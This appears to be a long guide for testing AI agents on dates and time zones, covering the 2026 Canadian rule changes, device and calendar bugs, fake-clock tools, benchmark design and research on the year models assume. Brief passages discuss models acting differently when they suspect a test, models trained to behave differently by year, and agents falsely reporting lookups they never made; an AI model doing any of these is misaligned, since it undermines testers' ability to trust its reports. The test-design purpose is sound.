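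For Power Automate, which runs scheduled tasks, Microsoft told customers in Manitoba to select Bogotá's time zone in the meantime. Bogotá is at -05:00 all year, so this gives the right time in Winnipeg from now on, but it does not work for old records. In January 2026 Winnipeg was still at -06:00, so a meeting held there at 09:00 appears as 10:00 in Bogotá time. If an agent applies the workaround, the tester should check whether its reports on the previous winter are still correct.

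Notified, a company that distributes press releases, did not yet offer the new Canadian zones on its platform, so its *Upcoming Canadian Time Zone Changes* (2026) told customers to select Toronto time and add two hours for British Columbia. This workaround is right only while Toronto is on standard time. Toronto's clocks are due to go forward on 14 March 2027, and the difference then becomes three hours. A tester can build a booking form without a Vancouver option and ask an agent to schedule releases for 10:00 Vancouver time on 10 and 17 March 2027. The correct entries are 12:00 and 13:00 Toronto time.

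### Nest and Lenovo clocks in November 2026

In October, Google warned that some phones in Canada might show the wrong time from 1 November (MobileSyrup, *Your phone could show the wrong time thanks to DST changes*, 2026). On 1 November, some of Google's Nest Hubs (small household displays) and Nest thermostats wrongly set their clocks back an hour, so an alarm set for 07:00 rang at 08:00. *Smart homes are in disarray after daylight saving time baffles Google Nest* (McNeal, 2026) describes reports from British Columbia, Alberta and Manitoba. Some owners were late for work, and others woke up cold because the heating had not come on.

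Lenovo's Smart Clock and Smart Clock Essential, which use Google Assistant, had a similar problem. On the Essential, the assistant gave the correct time when asked, but the clock's display was an hour behind. Mehta reports that a factory reset did not help, but that some owners got the right time by entering a home address in another region.

By 6 November, Google said it had solved the problem, which it had described as affecting a small subset of devices, but it did not explain the fix. *Google fixes daylight saving time bug affecting smart home devices* (Keverenge, 2026) suggests that the company made the change on its servers, because some clocks corrected themselves without their owners doing anything. Mehta says similar faults took months to fix after Jordan and Mexico changed their rules in 2022 and 2023.

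To reproduce this case, a tester can give an agent a simulated alarm clock that is an hour behind and a second source with the correct time. The user, in Calgary, asks for an alarm at 07:00 every weekday from 2 November. An agent that relies on the device's time will wake the user an hour late. An agent that notices the difference might set the alarm for 06:00, which works until the manufacturer corrects the clock and the alarm rings an hour early. The test should continue past a simulated correction on 6 November, and the agent should at least tell the user that the setting is temporary.

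### A Vancouver meeting saved in UTC

Calendars can show the wrong time even after they receive the new rules. Suppose that in February 2026 a user books a meeting in Vancouver for 09:00 on 9 December. Under the rule then in force, the December offset is -08:00, so the calendar calculates 09:00 + 8 hours = 17:00 UTC and saves only the UTC time. Later it receives release 2026b, which changes the December offset to -07:00, and it now displays the meeting at 17:00 − 7 hours = 10:00. No step raises an error, and the user arrives an hour late for a meeting that everyone else understood to be at 09:00.

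If the calendar had saved "9 December 2026, 09:00, America/Vancouver", it would have recalculated the UTC time as 16:00 after the update and continued to show 09:00. The same fix works for the Dublin meeting described earlier. Software can also store a future event's UTC time for sorting or sending reminders, but it has to recalculate that time whenever the rules change. UTC is the better choice for past events, because future laws can't change when they happened.

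The zone should be that of the place whose clocks set the event's time. If a Toronto company holds a call at noon Toronto time, a colleague in Vancouver would have joined at 09:00 under the old rule and now has to join at 10:00, so the change is correct in this case. An agent that books a call between two cities therefore has to know which city's time the participants agreed on.

Google Calendar had the same symptom. Google's *Fix Calendar events for Canadian daylight saving time* describes a team that booked a room in May 2026 for 09:00 on 4 November and later found the booking at 10:00. A second team, whose booking used the new rules, then reserved the room for 09:00. Moving the first team's meeting back to 09:00 therefore creates a conflict, and the room may decline it. Google planned to move most affected events back automatically in October, but not those that users had already corrected.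 For the remaining events, the web version shows a warning and lets the organiser choose whether to move them.

The organiser has to decide because the saved time alone does not show what the user meant. Three Vancouver meetings on 9 December might all appear at 10:00:

- A user booked the first in February for 09:00, and nobody has corrected it.
- A user booked the second in November for 10:00.
- A user booked the third in February for 10:00, saw it move to 11:00 and moved it back.

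Only the first of the three meetings needs to move. A tester can give an agent the meetings with their creation dates and edit histories and ask it to repair the calendar. If the agent moves all three, it creates two new errors. The tester can also include a room that someone else has already booked for 09:00, to see whether the agent reports the conflict.

Outlook users had to make a similar repair. Existing events did not move to the new zones automatically, and only the organiser could change a meeting for everyone. An agent working for a guest should therefore contact the organiser, since changing the guest's own copy would leave the others with a different time.

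### Samoa without 30 December 2011

Samoa moved from the eastern side of the international date line to the western side at the end of 29 December 2011 to share its working week with Australia and New Zealand. The next day in Samoa was 31 December. Its UTC offset went from -10:00 to +14:00, a jump of 24 hours, while UTC and Unix time continued as normal.

Samoa skipped 30 December 2011, so software that subtracts one date from another miscounts any stay that spans that date. A guest who checked in to a Samoan hotel on 28 December 2011 and left on 2 January 2012 stayed four nights, but subtracting the dates gives five. A tester can ask an agent to prepare the guest's bill and use the same dates a year earlier as a comparison. Another task is to check that a Samoan office has a backup for every day of December 2011. The agent should find that no backup is missing, although there is no file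 for the 30th.

### Lebanon in March 2023

Lebanon was due to put its clocks forward on the night of 25 March 2023. Two days earlier, the caretaker prime minister, Najib Mikati, postponed the change until 21 April, so that during Ramadan the daily fast would end an hour earlier by the clock. The Maronite Church and many schools and broadcasters refused to follow the decision, and for several days people in the same city used two different times. On 27 March the government gave in and moved the official change to the night of 29 March.

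The maintainers of the time-zone database added the postponement in release 2023b and removed it in 2023c less than a week later. Machines that received only 2023b stayed an hour behind into April. Current releases omit the postponement and show Beirut at +03:00 from 26 March.

A log entry marked 12:00 in Beirut on 28 March 2023 can therefore mean 09:00 UTC, if the writer had changed the clock, or 10:00 UTC, if the writer followed the government. A date library gives only 09:00 UTC. When a tester asks an agent to convert such an entry, a good response mentions the dispute or looks for evidence of which time the writer used. If the task states that the entry is from a government office that followed the official time, 10:00 UTC is correct, and the tester should not use the library's result as the answer key.

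### iPhone alarms in 2010 and 2011

When European clocks went back on 31 October 2010, iPhones showed the correct time, but many repeating alarms rang an hour late the next morning. A few weeks earlier, alarms in Australia had rung an hour early after clocks there went forward. An alarm test should therefore check when the alarm rings as well as what the clock shows.

The iPhone's alarms failed again on 1 and 2 January 2011, when no clocks had changed. This time, alarms set to ring once did not ring, while repeating alarms worked. Apple said all alarms would work properly from 3 January but did not publish the cause.

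One possible explanation involves week numbers. Under the international standard ISO 8601, weeks start on Monday and each belongs to a single year. The first two days of January 2011 belonged to the last week of 2010, and the first week of 2011 began on the 3rd. Some date libraries use `yyyy` for the calendar year and `YYYY` for the year to which the week belongs, and programmers often confuse them. This mistake is easy to test for, whether or not Apple made it. The next suitable dates are 1 to 3 January 2027, which belong to the last week of 2026. An agent that uses `YYYY` to label invoices from those days will give them the year 2026.

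### Other zone features worth testing

Several features of time zones cause errors even when the law hasn't changed. The table gives an example of each, with an answer a tester can check.

| Feature | Place and date | Correct result | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45-minute offset | Kathmandu, any current date | 09:00 is 03:15 UTC | Code stores offsets in whole hours |
| Negative 30-minute offset | St John's, Newfoundland, 15 January 2026 | 12:00 is 15:30 UTC | Code reads -03:30 as minus three hours plus 30 minutes |
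| Half-hour clock change | Lord Howe Island, Australia, 4 April 2027 | 01:45 comes twice, 30 minutes apart | Code assumes that clocks always move by an hour |
| Clock change at midnight | Cairo, 25 April 2025 | The day begins at 01:00 | Code stores a date as midnight, which did not exist |
| Date line | Samoa and American Samoa, any current date | Same time of day, one date apart | Code compares times without dates |
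| Different dates for clock changes | New York and London, 14 to 27 March 2027 | 09:00 in New York is 13:00 in London | Code assumes a fixed difference of five hours |

Lord Howe Island is at UTC+10:30 in winter and UTC+11:00 in summer. On 4 April 2027 its clocks go back from 02:00 to 01:30, so only half an hour repeats. An agent that subtracts a full hour will be wrong by 30 minutes for the next six months.

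A flight across the date line can land on the day before it left. The flight from Samoa to American Samoa takes less than an hour, but their UTC offsets are +13:00 and -11:00, so a passenger who leaves at 10:00 on Tuesday 8 December 2026 lands before 11:00 on Monday the 7th. An agent that treats an arrival before the departure as a typing error might change the date and book the hotel for the wrong night. For about an hour each day, three dates are in use at once. At 10:30 UTC on 8 December, it is 23:30 on the 7th in American Samoa and 00:30 on the 9th on Kiritimati, an island in Kiribati.

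New York and London are normally five hours apart. In 2027 the United States puts its clocks forward on 14 March and Britain two weeks later, so the difference is four hours for those two weeks, and again from 31 October to 6 November. During these periods, recurring meetings between the two cities move by an hour for one side. Sydney's clocks go back a few weeks after New York's go forward, so the difference between those cities is 16 hours in January, 15 in late March and 14 in July. If a tester asks for the same conversion on one date from each of these three periods, an agent that has memorised a single difference will get only one right.

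## Setting the date, and what agents take it to be

To test an agent on a difficult date, a tester usually has to make the agent's surroundings show that date, and setting one source is rarely enough. If the instructions give 14 March 2027, when the clocks change, but the test runs in December 2026, the `date` command, a newly created file and a news website will all show December. The agent then has to decide which date to believe, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the clock change.

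### Where an agent can find the date

| Source | How to set it | What may still show another date |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the date, time and time zone in the text that the harness sends | A date that the model's provider adds |
| System clock | Use a fake-time library or a virtual machine | Databases and services on other machines |
| File times | Change them with `touch -d` after copying the files | Dates written inside the files |
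| Commit history | Set `GIT_AUTHOR_DATE` and `GIT_COMMITTER_DATE` when creating commits | Release notes and copyright lines |
| Certificates | Issue test certificates that are valid on the chosen date | Certificates of real websites |
| Web pages | Serve saved copies from a local server | Live search results |
| Software packages | Offer only versions released by the chosen date | The system clock |
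| Training data | No setting; note the model's knowledge cutoff | Everything the model recalls from memory |

Package versions are easy to forget when setting a date. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents update old Python projects, controls them with a proxy between the installer and Python's public package index. The proxy passes on only the versions that existed on a chosen date, so an unmodified installer recreates that day's environment. Versions also affect tasks that never mention a date. Among projects whose tests passed with packages from their own time, 36.8% failed at least one test with newer packages.

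Restoring old packages without changing the clock can cause failures too. In GNU Guix's *time-bomb with openssl-1.1.1l; failure of time-machine 2022-03-19*, a user of the Guix package manager tried to rebuild a software environment from March 2022. Guix restored the old version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but its tests depended on the date and no longer passed.

### Fake clocks for single programs

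The lightest method replaces the date functions inside one program. Freezegun does this for Python and MockDate for JavaScript. Agents sometimes need such tools themselves. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) includes a bug in the JavaScript date library Day.js, which made the library describe a date in April 2020 as "Infinity years ago". The expected output was "4 months ago", which is correct only if the current date is in August 2020. In one run, an agent used MockDate to set the date to 22 August 2020 and wrote a test that reproduced the bug, but in another run the same agent created a test file and left it empty.

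Freezing the date makes a test repeatable, but it can hide a fault. A bug report filed with AWS CLI (2024), Amazon's command-line tool, describes tests that failed during British Summer Time because their timestamps were an hour off. The reporter usually freezes the date in such tests so that they fail all year instead of for six months. That works only if the frozen date falls in summer, because these tests would always pass with a date in January. A tester therefore needs one frozen date on each side of the clock change.

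Freezegun and MockDate do not affect a database or a shell command outside the program. On Unix-like systems, libfaketime covers more. It loads alongside a program, intercepts its requests for the time and returns a chosen value. This command opens a shell two minutes before New York's clocks go forward:

```
TZ=America/New_York faketime '2027-03-14 01:58:00' bash
```

Commands that the agent runs from this shell inherit the fake clock. Programs that read the time from the operating system without using the standard C library, as many Go programs do, still get the real date. The operating system also records the real time on new files.

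Bitcoin's developers ran into other gaps in date faking in January 2026. According to Bitcoin Core's *Guix builds fail after 2026*, the software stopped building because a certificate in the tests of one of its build tools had expired on 1 January. Faking a date in 2025 during the preparation step got the builds working again. The developers discussed a permanent repair in Bitcoin Core's *guix* (2026), where one pointed out that libfaketime does not change dates written in configuration files. The build also used libfaketime only while generating the test certificates, then ran the tests with the real date.

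Sometimes a fake clock is not an option. When an expired certificate broke OpenSSL's tests, a developer quoted in GNU Guix's *OpenSSL 1.1.1n test failures due to expired certificates (time bomb)* tried a similar tool, datefudge, which "for some reason" did not work. Libfaketime could not be used because building it required OpenSSL, so the developers skipped the test. Before giving an agent a fake clock, a tester should have every tool in the test print the time it reads.

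### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own clock, so setting it once changes the date for every program in the machine. The tester has to switch off time synchronisation with both the physical computer and time servers, or the clock will soon return to the present. A Linux container can't be given its own date this way, because it shares the wall clock of the machine it runs on.

Moving the clock far ahead breaks encrypted connections. Certificates of public websites are valid for only months, so a machine set to January 2038 will reject them all as expired. If the harness runs on that machine, it will probably fail to reach the model. The harness should therefore run on a different machine set to the real date, and only the agent's tools should run in the virtual machine.

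Tests that change the clock can also contain date errors. FreeIPA's *Nightly test failure* describes a case in software for managing logins. On 28 February 2024, a test moved the clock forward three years and a day, then back by the same amount, and ended a day late. The forward move reached 1 March 2027, and three years and a day before that is 29 February 2024. A second test then made the same moves and ended on 1 March, while another machine still showed 28 February. A similar test, which moved the clock by 15 years, left two machines a day apart, and authentication through the login system Kerberos then failed. Moving the clock by 1,096 days each way would have avoided the three-year error. The developers were inclined to leave the fault unfixed because it would not return until 2028.

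Running the tools at the chosen date without an agent first helps testers avoid blaming the agent for a failure that would have occurred anyway. Developers of httplib2, a Python library for web requests, found that its tests failed when the date was in 2028. They replaced a test certificate that was due to expire that August with one that lasts until the end of 2049.

### Dates in simulated services

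Benchmarks with simulated services avoid most of these problems. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents answer customers of an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. The airline agent's instructions begin "The current time is 2024-05-15 15:00:00 EST." The agent has no clock tool that could contradict this line, and the time stays 15:00 however long the conversation lasts. The correct outcome is therefore the same whenever the test runs.

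The time-zone label is ambiguous, however, because EST means UTC-05:00 but New York is at UTC-04:00 in May. The airline allows customers to cancel any booking within 24 hours. If a customer booked at 15:30 New York time on 14 May, 23.5 hours have passed if "EST" is read as New York time, and 24.5 if it is read literally. Writing "15 May 2024, 15:00, America/New_York (UTC-04:00)" would remove the ambiguity.

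*ARE* (2025) has a moving clock. Like the earlier benchmark AppWorld, it gives agents simulated apps, such as an email program, with data that the tester controls. When the agent calls a tool to wait, the simulation stops following real time and jumps from one scheduled event to the next. A scenario of several hours then takes minutes, which suits tests that run across a clock change or the end of a month.

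Simulated apps contain only the date faults that their programmers put in, on purpose or by accident. A simulated calendar in which Vancouver always has the same offset cannot reproduce the meeting that moved from 09:00 to 10:00. To test how agents cope with such faults, a tester has to build them in or use the real software.

### Benchmarks that stopped working

Benchmarks on live websites cannot hold the date constant, and many of their tasks expire. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark, includes tasks on the travel sites Booking and Google Flights with dates in 2023 and 2024. *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates of 64 such tasks forward by three years, keeping the month, day and length of stay. It also left out 16 tasks with outdated text. Because of changes like these, its results cannot be compared with those on the full set.

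Moving a date by whole years also changes the day of the week. 1 December was a Friday in 2023 and is a Tuesday in 2026, so a weekend trip becomes a midweek one, with different prices and perhaps different flights. A check-in on 29 February 2024 would have no counterpart in 2027.

Other groups repaired WebVoyager differently. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the makers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. The makers of another agent, Skyvern, rewrote tasks in ways that made them easier, such as changing a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars. Two agents with the same WebVoyager score may therefore have been tested on quite different tasks.

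Outdated reference answers are common in web tasks, and an agent can lose marks for giving the correct current answer. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the older web tasks it reviewed were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. In *WebFovea* (2026), the reference answers to 13 of 100 tasks no longer matched the live website or used a different definition of the quantity in question.

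Some benchmark makers now plan for their tasks going out of date. *Fara-7B* (2025) introduced a set of tasks designed to work until at least the end of November 2025. Tasks about flights, hotels and tickets expire fastest, but others stop working when a restaurant closes or a company stops hiring. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses tasks that depend as little as possible on the date. It also promises regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks, and keeps every old version so that earlier results still make sense. *WebFovea* suggests storing a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer.

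Relative dates, such as "next Tuesday", keep a task from expiring but can change its difficulty. "Schedule the backup for 02:30 next Sunday, New York time" is an ordinary task in February 2027, but in the second week of March the requested time falls in the hour skipped when daylight saving time starts. The tester therefore has to record the date of every run.

### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

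Even if every external source shows the chosen date, the model's training reflects an earlier one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) measures this in two ways.

For the verb-tense task, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looked at the probabilities of the next word. A model should prefer "was" when the year in the sentence is 1960 and "will" when it is 2040. The researchers added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past total is lower than the present and future total. For example, if the totals were 55% past and 40% present or future for 2022, and 45% and 50% for 2023, the implied year would be 2023.

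They tried this on 13 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The models' training data ended between September 2020 and December 2023. The implied year was off from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for an earlier method based on how well a model predicts text from different periods. Asking about months as well as years reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, and put one model's date at January 2029, five years too late.

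The implied year seems to come from the tenses in the training text. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on two collections of text in turn. For its one-billion-parameter version, the smallest, the implied year was 2021 after the first collection and 2023 after the second. Counting how often each year appeared with each tense in the two collections showed a shift in the same direction.

In the second task, the researchers asked directly for the current year, in ten different wordings. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the small OLMo 2 model gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely. After that training, it always answered 2023, the most common year in the training examples. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those examples, the model answered 2223.

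They then tested whether instructions could change both the year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply. They told a model "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in turn. A version of the small OLMo 2 model trained on a line of this kind stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. When told that it was 2041, for example, it stated 2041 but used verb tenses that implied 2024. A version without that training scored 50.7% and 1.4%.

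The 1.7% match rate could have been at most 3.4%, because the implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, and only 12 of the 351 given years are in that range. The model matched six of those 12, so it did much better than the overall figure suggests on years close to its training data, which are the ones an agent normally has to deal with.

Larger models gave mixed results:

| Model | Stated year matched | Verb tense matched |
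|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

The researchers also changed the small model's parameters directly. They could set either year to a chosen value, but this barely changed the other.

Asking an agent for the year is a weak check, because the agent may answer correctly and still write as if it were an earlier year. A better test is to set the date to December 2026 and have the agent write a newsletter from notes on a conference in June 2026. If the agent writes that the conference "will take place", it has made a mistake that the direct question would not have revealed. The tester can also check which years the agent adds to its web searches.

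The study measured which word models predicted next in short sentences, and none of the models used tools, so it does not show that agents get due dates wrong. If an agent passes the right date to a date library, the result does not depend on which verb tense the model predicts. The models given a year in their instructions were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

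In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to a TechCrunch story reposted by BusinessGhana, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it would not accept that the date was 17 November 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of trickery, called the evidence AI-generated and listed supposed signs of forgery in the images.

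Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model found the same news itself, accepted the date and apologised. This was only one conversation, not an experiment, but it suggests that how a date reaches a model can affect whether the model accepts it. A tester can check this by giving the same date in separate runs through the user's message, the instructions and a tool.

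Search did not remove the problem entirely. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026), a blog post, describes similar reasoning in Gemini 3.0 Pro with search results available. The model correctly named the head of the US Department of War, but its visible reasoning treated the 2026 news reports it had found as satire or an "alternate reality". According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time and tokens (the units of text that users pay for) on such doubts. A test that scores only the final answer would not measure this extra time and token use.

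Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. A Google instruction template for the smaller model Gemini 3 Flash, as copied by the website Tabbit in September 2026, includes the line "Remember it is 2026 this year." It also gives the knowledge cutoff as January 2025 and tells the model to use the current date in its searches.

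Tabbit adds that the application should fill in the year each time it runs. A developer who copies the line unchanged will give the model the wrong year from 1 January 2027. A tester can check for this by setting the clock to that day, asking for "this year's public holidays" and seeing which year the agent searches for.

Gemini 3 is no longer Google's newest model, and a few conversations with it are little evidence of how other models behave. The test takes little enough work to repeat with each new model. The tester needs a handful of recent news stories and a log of the agent's searches and, where the provider shows it, its reasoning.

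### When a date looks like a test

Many boundary dates are far from the present, which a model may take as a sign that the task is artificial. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives an example in which the model reasoned that it was probably being tested and treated the stated date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence, even though the date was correct. If a true date a year or so after the training data can have this effect, 19 January 2038 might too.

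This matters because a model that believes nothing is at stake may behave differently, for instance by skipping a check or treating the task as a puzzle. But the evidence is a few examples from one model. They don't show how often an implausible date makes a model suspicious, or whether the suspicion changes what an agent does.

A comparison date in the same period helps separate the two effects. For the 2038 limit, the ordinary date should be 5 January 2038 instead of a day in 2026. That date is as implausible as 19 January 2038, so if an agent succeeds on the 5th and fails on the 19th, the counter is the likely cause. To roughly estimate the effect of implausibility itself, the tester can compare success on two ordinary dates, 5 January 2038 and 5 January 2027, provided the tools work equally well on both.

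If the model's reasoning is visible, the tester can also count the runs in which it mentions a test, a simulation or a wrong clock. The absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the model had no such suspicion, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Google's guide recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. This may stop the model from rejecting the date, but it could also reveal that the scenario is invented. A tester who uses such a line should include it in both the boundary-date and ordinary-date runs. Putting the distant date in the task instead of on the clock usually avoids the problem.

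Van Adrichem and colleagues note that researchers have also deliberately trained models to act differently depending on the year. Tests on a single date cannot reveal this behaviour.

### A four-way date test

An invoice task can show how an agent establishes the date. The user writes, "Create an invoice for this work, dated today, with payment due in 30 days." The tester chooses 30 January 2027 as the date, so payment is due on 1 March 2027. The tester runs the task under four conditions.

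| Condition | What the agent receives | Good result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date given | Instructions state 30 January 2027; no clock tool | Due date of 1 March 2027 | A year from the training data |
| Date available by tool | No date in the instructions; `date` returns 30 January 2027 | The agent runs `date`, then gives 1 March 2027 | A guess without running `date` |
| Date absent | No stated date, clock or dated files | The agent asks for the date or leaves it blank and says so | An invented date |
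| Dates in conflict | Instructions state 30 January; `date` returns 2 February 2027 | The agent checks another source and reports the conflict | The agent picks one date without comment |

A wrong answer often reveals where the agent got the date. If a payment is due 30 days after 30 January, an answer of 29 February 2024 means that the agent assumed the year was 2024, a leap year. If the invoice has the right day but the wrong year, the agent may have combined a date from a tool with a year from memory.

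The condition without a date is the hardest to set up. File times, log entries and folder names can reveal the date. Some harnesses add it automatically, so the tester should save the complete text that reaches the model and search it for dates. This may be impossible with a hosted product, because the provider does not always show its instructions. An agent that finds the date in a log file the tester overlooked has not made an error, and the tester should move that run to the second condition.

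When the instructions and the clock give different dates, the agent must be able to find out which is right. In the example, the session has been open for three days, so the instructions are out of date and the clock is right. An email that arrived on 2 February can confirm this, and the payment is then due on 4 March. A second version should have correct instructions and a clock that has fallen back to 2012. Otherwise an agent that always trusts the clock would pass without comparing it with anything.

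Small conflicts are worth testing separately. At 20:00 in New York on 30 January, a server on UTC already shows the 31st, and both dates are correct. The agent should convert between the zones instead of reporting an error. If the user is in New York, the invoice date remains 30 January.

Each condition needs repeated runs with the same files and tools. The tester should record whether the invoice was right and whether the agent checked the date before writing it. An agent that writes the invoice first and runs `date` afterwards may still get it right, but it might not check next time.

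### Rules newer than the training data

An agent can know today's date and still apply outdated rules. Testing for this requires rules that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff. For many current models, the 2026 changes to Canadian clocks and the October vote to end leap seconds are good test cases.

An evaluator might ask the agent, "When it is 09:00 in Calgary on 15 December 2026, what time is it in Denver?" Calgary is now at -06:00 all year and Denver is at -07:00 in December, so the answer is 08:00. Under the old rule, it would have been 09:00. For 15 July 2026, the answer is 09:00 under both rules, so asking about that date checks whether the agent can do the conversion at all.

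Stated cutoffs are often approximate, so the tester should first ask each question several times with all tools switched off. If the model regularly gives the new answer and mentions the change, the new rule is probably in its training data and the question belongs in another test. The verb-tense method can give a rough cutoff for a base model, but it requires next-word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

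The main run then gives the agent a search tool or an up-to-date date library. The tester scores the answer and the lookup separately:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the rule | Pass | The source was outdated, or the agent misread it |
| The agent answered from memory | A lucky guess, or newer training data than expected | Outdated knowledge |

Testers can confirm a lookup only from the log, because an agent may write that it has "checked the current rules" without having called any tool. They should count that as a false report. Calling a date library is a lookup, but a library with release 2026a still gives 09:00 for the Calgary question. A harder version of the test provides both this old library and a search tool that finds the provincial announcement. A good agent would notice that the library and the announcement conflict and find out which is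 newer.

Some questions should involve rules that did not change. Toronto is useful because Ontario's law to end its clock changes still can't take effect until Quebec and New York do the same. On 15 December 2026 Toronto is at -05:00, as in earlier years. An agent that finds a report of the law and answers -04:00 has not checked whether the law is in force.

The tester can also repeat these questions with and without today's date in the instructions. A model that assumes it is still 2025 may not look for changes made in 2026. Google's template states both the date and the knowledge cutoff. If adding those two lines makes lookups more frequent, they are an easy improvement to the harness.

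## Testing date and time-zone arithmetic

An agent that knows today's date and the current time-zone rules can still miscalculate. Arithmetic questions are an easy way to find such mistakes, because a tester can generate thousands of them and have a program mark the answers. This works only if each question has one right answer, but many everyday questions about dates have two or three.

### Writing a question with one answer

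Suppose a tester asks, "When is 02:30 on 14 March 2027 in New York, in UTC?" Clocks there skip that hour. An agent could reasonably reply that the time does not exist, move it to 03:30, or use 03:00, the first moment after the gap. A better version states the zone, the release of the time-zone database, the policy for missing and repeated hours, and the form of the answer:

```
Zone: America/New_York. Time-zone database release: 2026c.
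If the local time does not exist, answer NO_SUCH_TIME.
If it occurs twice, give both instants, earlier first, joined by ||.
Otherwise answer as YYYY-MM-DDThh:mm:ss±hh:mm.
Write the answer and nothing else.
```

Which instant is 02:30 on 14 March 2027?
```

The right answer is now NO_SUCH_TIME. To confirm it, the tester converts 02:30 to UTC using each offset in use around that date, then checks what New York clocks show at that moment. At -05:00, 02:30 becomes 07:30 UTC, when the clocks show 03:30. At -04:00, it becomes 06:30 UTC, when they show 01:30. Neither result is 02:30, so that time doesn't exist on that date. The same check works for any local time near a clock change. If only one offset gives the original time, that time occurs once, and if both do, it occurs twice.

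The policy determines the answer:

| Local time in New York | Policy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2027, 02:30 | Report a missing time | `NO_SUCH_TIME` |
| 14 March 2027, 02:30 | Move it forward by the length of the gap | `2027-03-14T03:30:00-04:00` |
| 14 March 2027, 02:30 | Use the first moment after the gap | `2027-03-14T03:00:00-04:00` |
| 7 November 2027, 01:30 | Use the first occurrence | `2027-11-07T01:30:00-04:00` |
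| 7 November 2027, 01:30 | Use the second occurrence | `2027-11-07T01:30:00-05:00` |
| 7 November 2027, 01:30 | Give both | Both instants, earlier first |

The time-zone database release can matter just as much. In Vancouver, 02:30 on 14 March 2027 does not exist under release 2026a, which still has the clocks going forward that night. It is a valid time under 2026b, `2027-03-14T02:30:00-07:00`.

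Questions about durations should also ask for the offset, because some mistakes can't be seen from the clock time alone. If a job in New York starts at 01:30 on 14 March 2027 and runs for 45 minutes, it ends at `2027-03-14T03:15:00-04:00`. An agent that answers 02:15 with the offset -05:00 has the right instant but gives a local time that New York clocks skipped that day. With the offset -04:00, 02:15 would be 06:15 UTC, 15 minutes before the job started.

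The wording of test questions needs the same care. The date meant by "in ten business days" depends on which holidays are excluded and whether the first day counts, and people disagree about which day "next Monday" is. A question about a period of time should specify whether the period includes its endpoint.

An agent that answered NO_SUCH_TIME to everything would get every missing-hour question right. The tester therefore needs to include questions in the same form about times that exist, such as 02:30 on 15 March, and to count separately how many missing times the agent recognised and how many real times it rejected. It also helps to offer a separate response, such as UNKNOWN, for when the agent cannot work out the answer.

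### CivilTime-Bench

In November 2026, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* introduced CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark of questions with fixed answer formats. Each stored answer is a date or week number, a single timestamp with its offset, a pair of timestamps for an ambiguous time, an interval, or the word ABSTAIN when no valid instant exists.

The questions fall into 11 types. Three concern clock changes: missing hours, repeated hours with the first or second occurrence specified, and times that may be ambiguous. Two cover adding time within a time zone and converting times across the date line. The other six cover business days, relative days such as "the Monday after next", dates that meet a condition, intervals, ISO week numbers and the first day of a week.

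A program generated 10,000 test questions and 60,011 training questions. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, wrote another 500 test questions that imitate real requests about schedules, logs and billing. Three people answered these 500 independently, then settled their disagreements.

The researchers tested seven models with two kinds of prompt. The short prompt gave minimal instructions, and the full one also explained the time conventions and answer formats. These are the results on the 500 realistic questions:

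| Model | Correct, short prompt | Valid format, short prompt | Correct, full prompt | Valid format, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 95.6% | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 96.8% | 63.0% | 99.4% |
| Phi-4 | 28.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 56.2% | 20.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 56.8% | 30.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 64.2% |
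| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 99.6% |

Llama's zeros are not a result about dates. It was a base model and mostly repeated the short prompt.

### Scoring format and correctness separately

A single accuracy score does not show whether a model improved at arithmetic or at formatting its answers. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 28.0% to 45.0% with the full prompt, but the prompt seems to have helped mainly with formatting. The share of its answers in a valid format rose from 54.0% to 100%, while the share of those valid answers that were correct fell from 52% to 45%. Gemma improved on both measures, with the correct share of its valid answers rising from 21% to 30%.

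The scoring program extracts the answer from any surrounding text and standardises small differences, for instance by adding missing seconds, but does no date calculations. An answer counts as correct only if the result matches the stored one exactly, so a time that is one minute off scores the same as one that is a day off. A separate measure checks whether the model's output followed the format before this cleaning.

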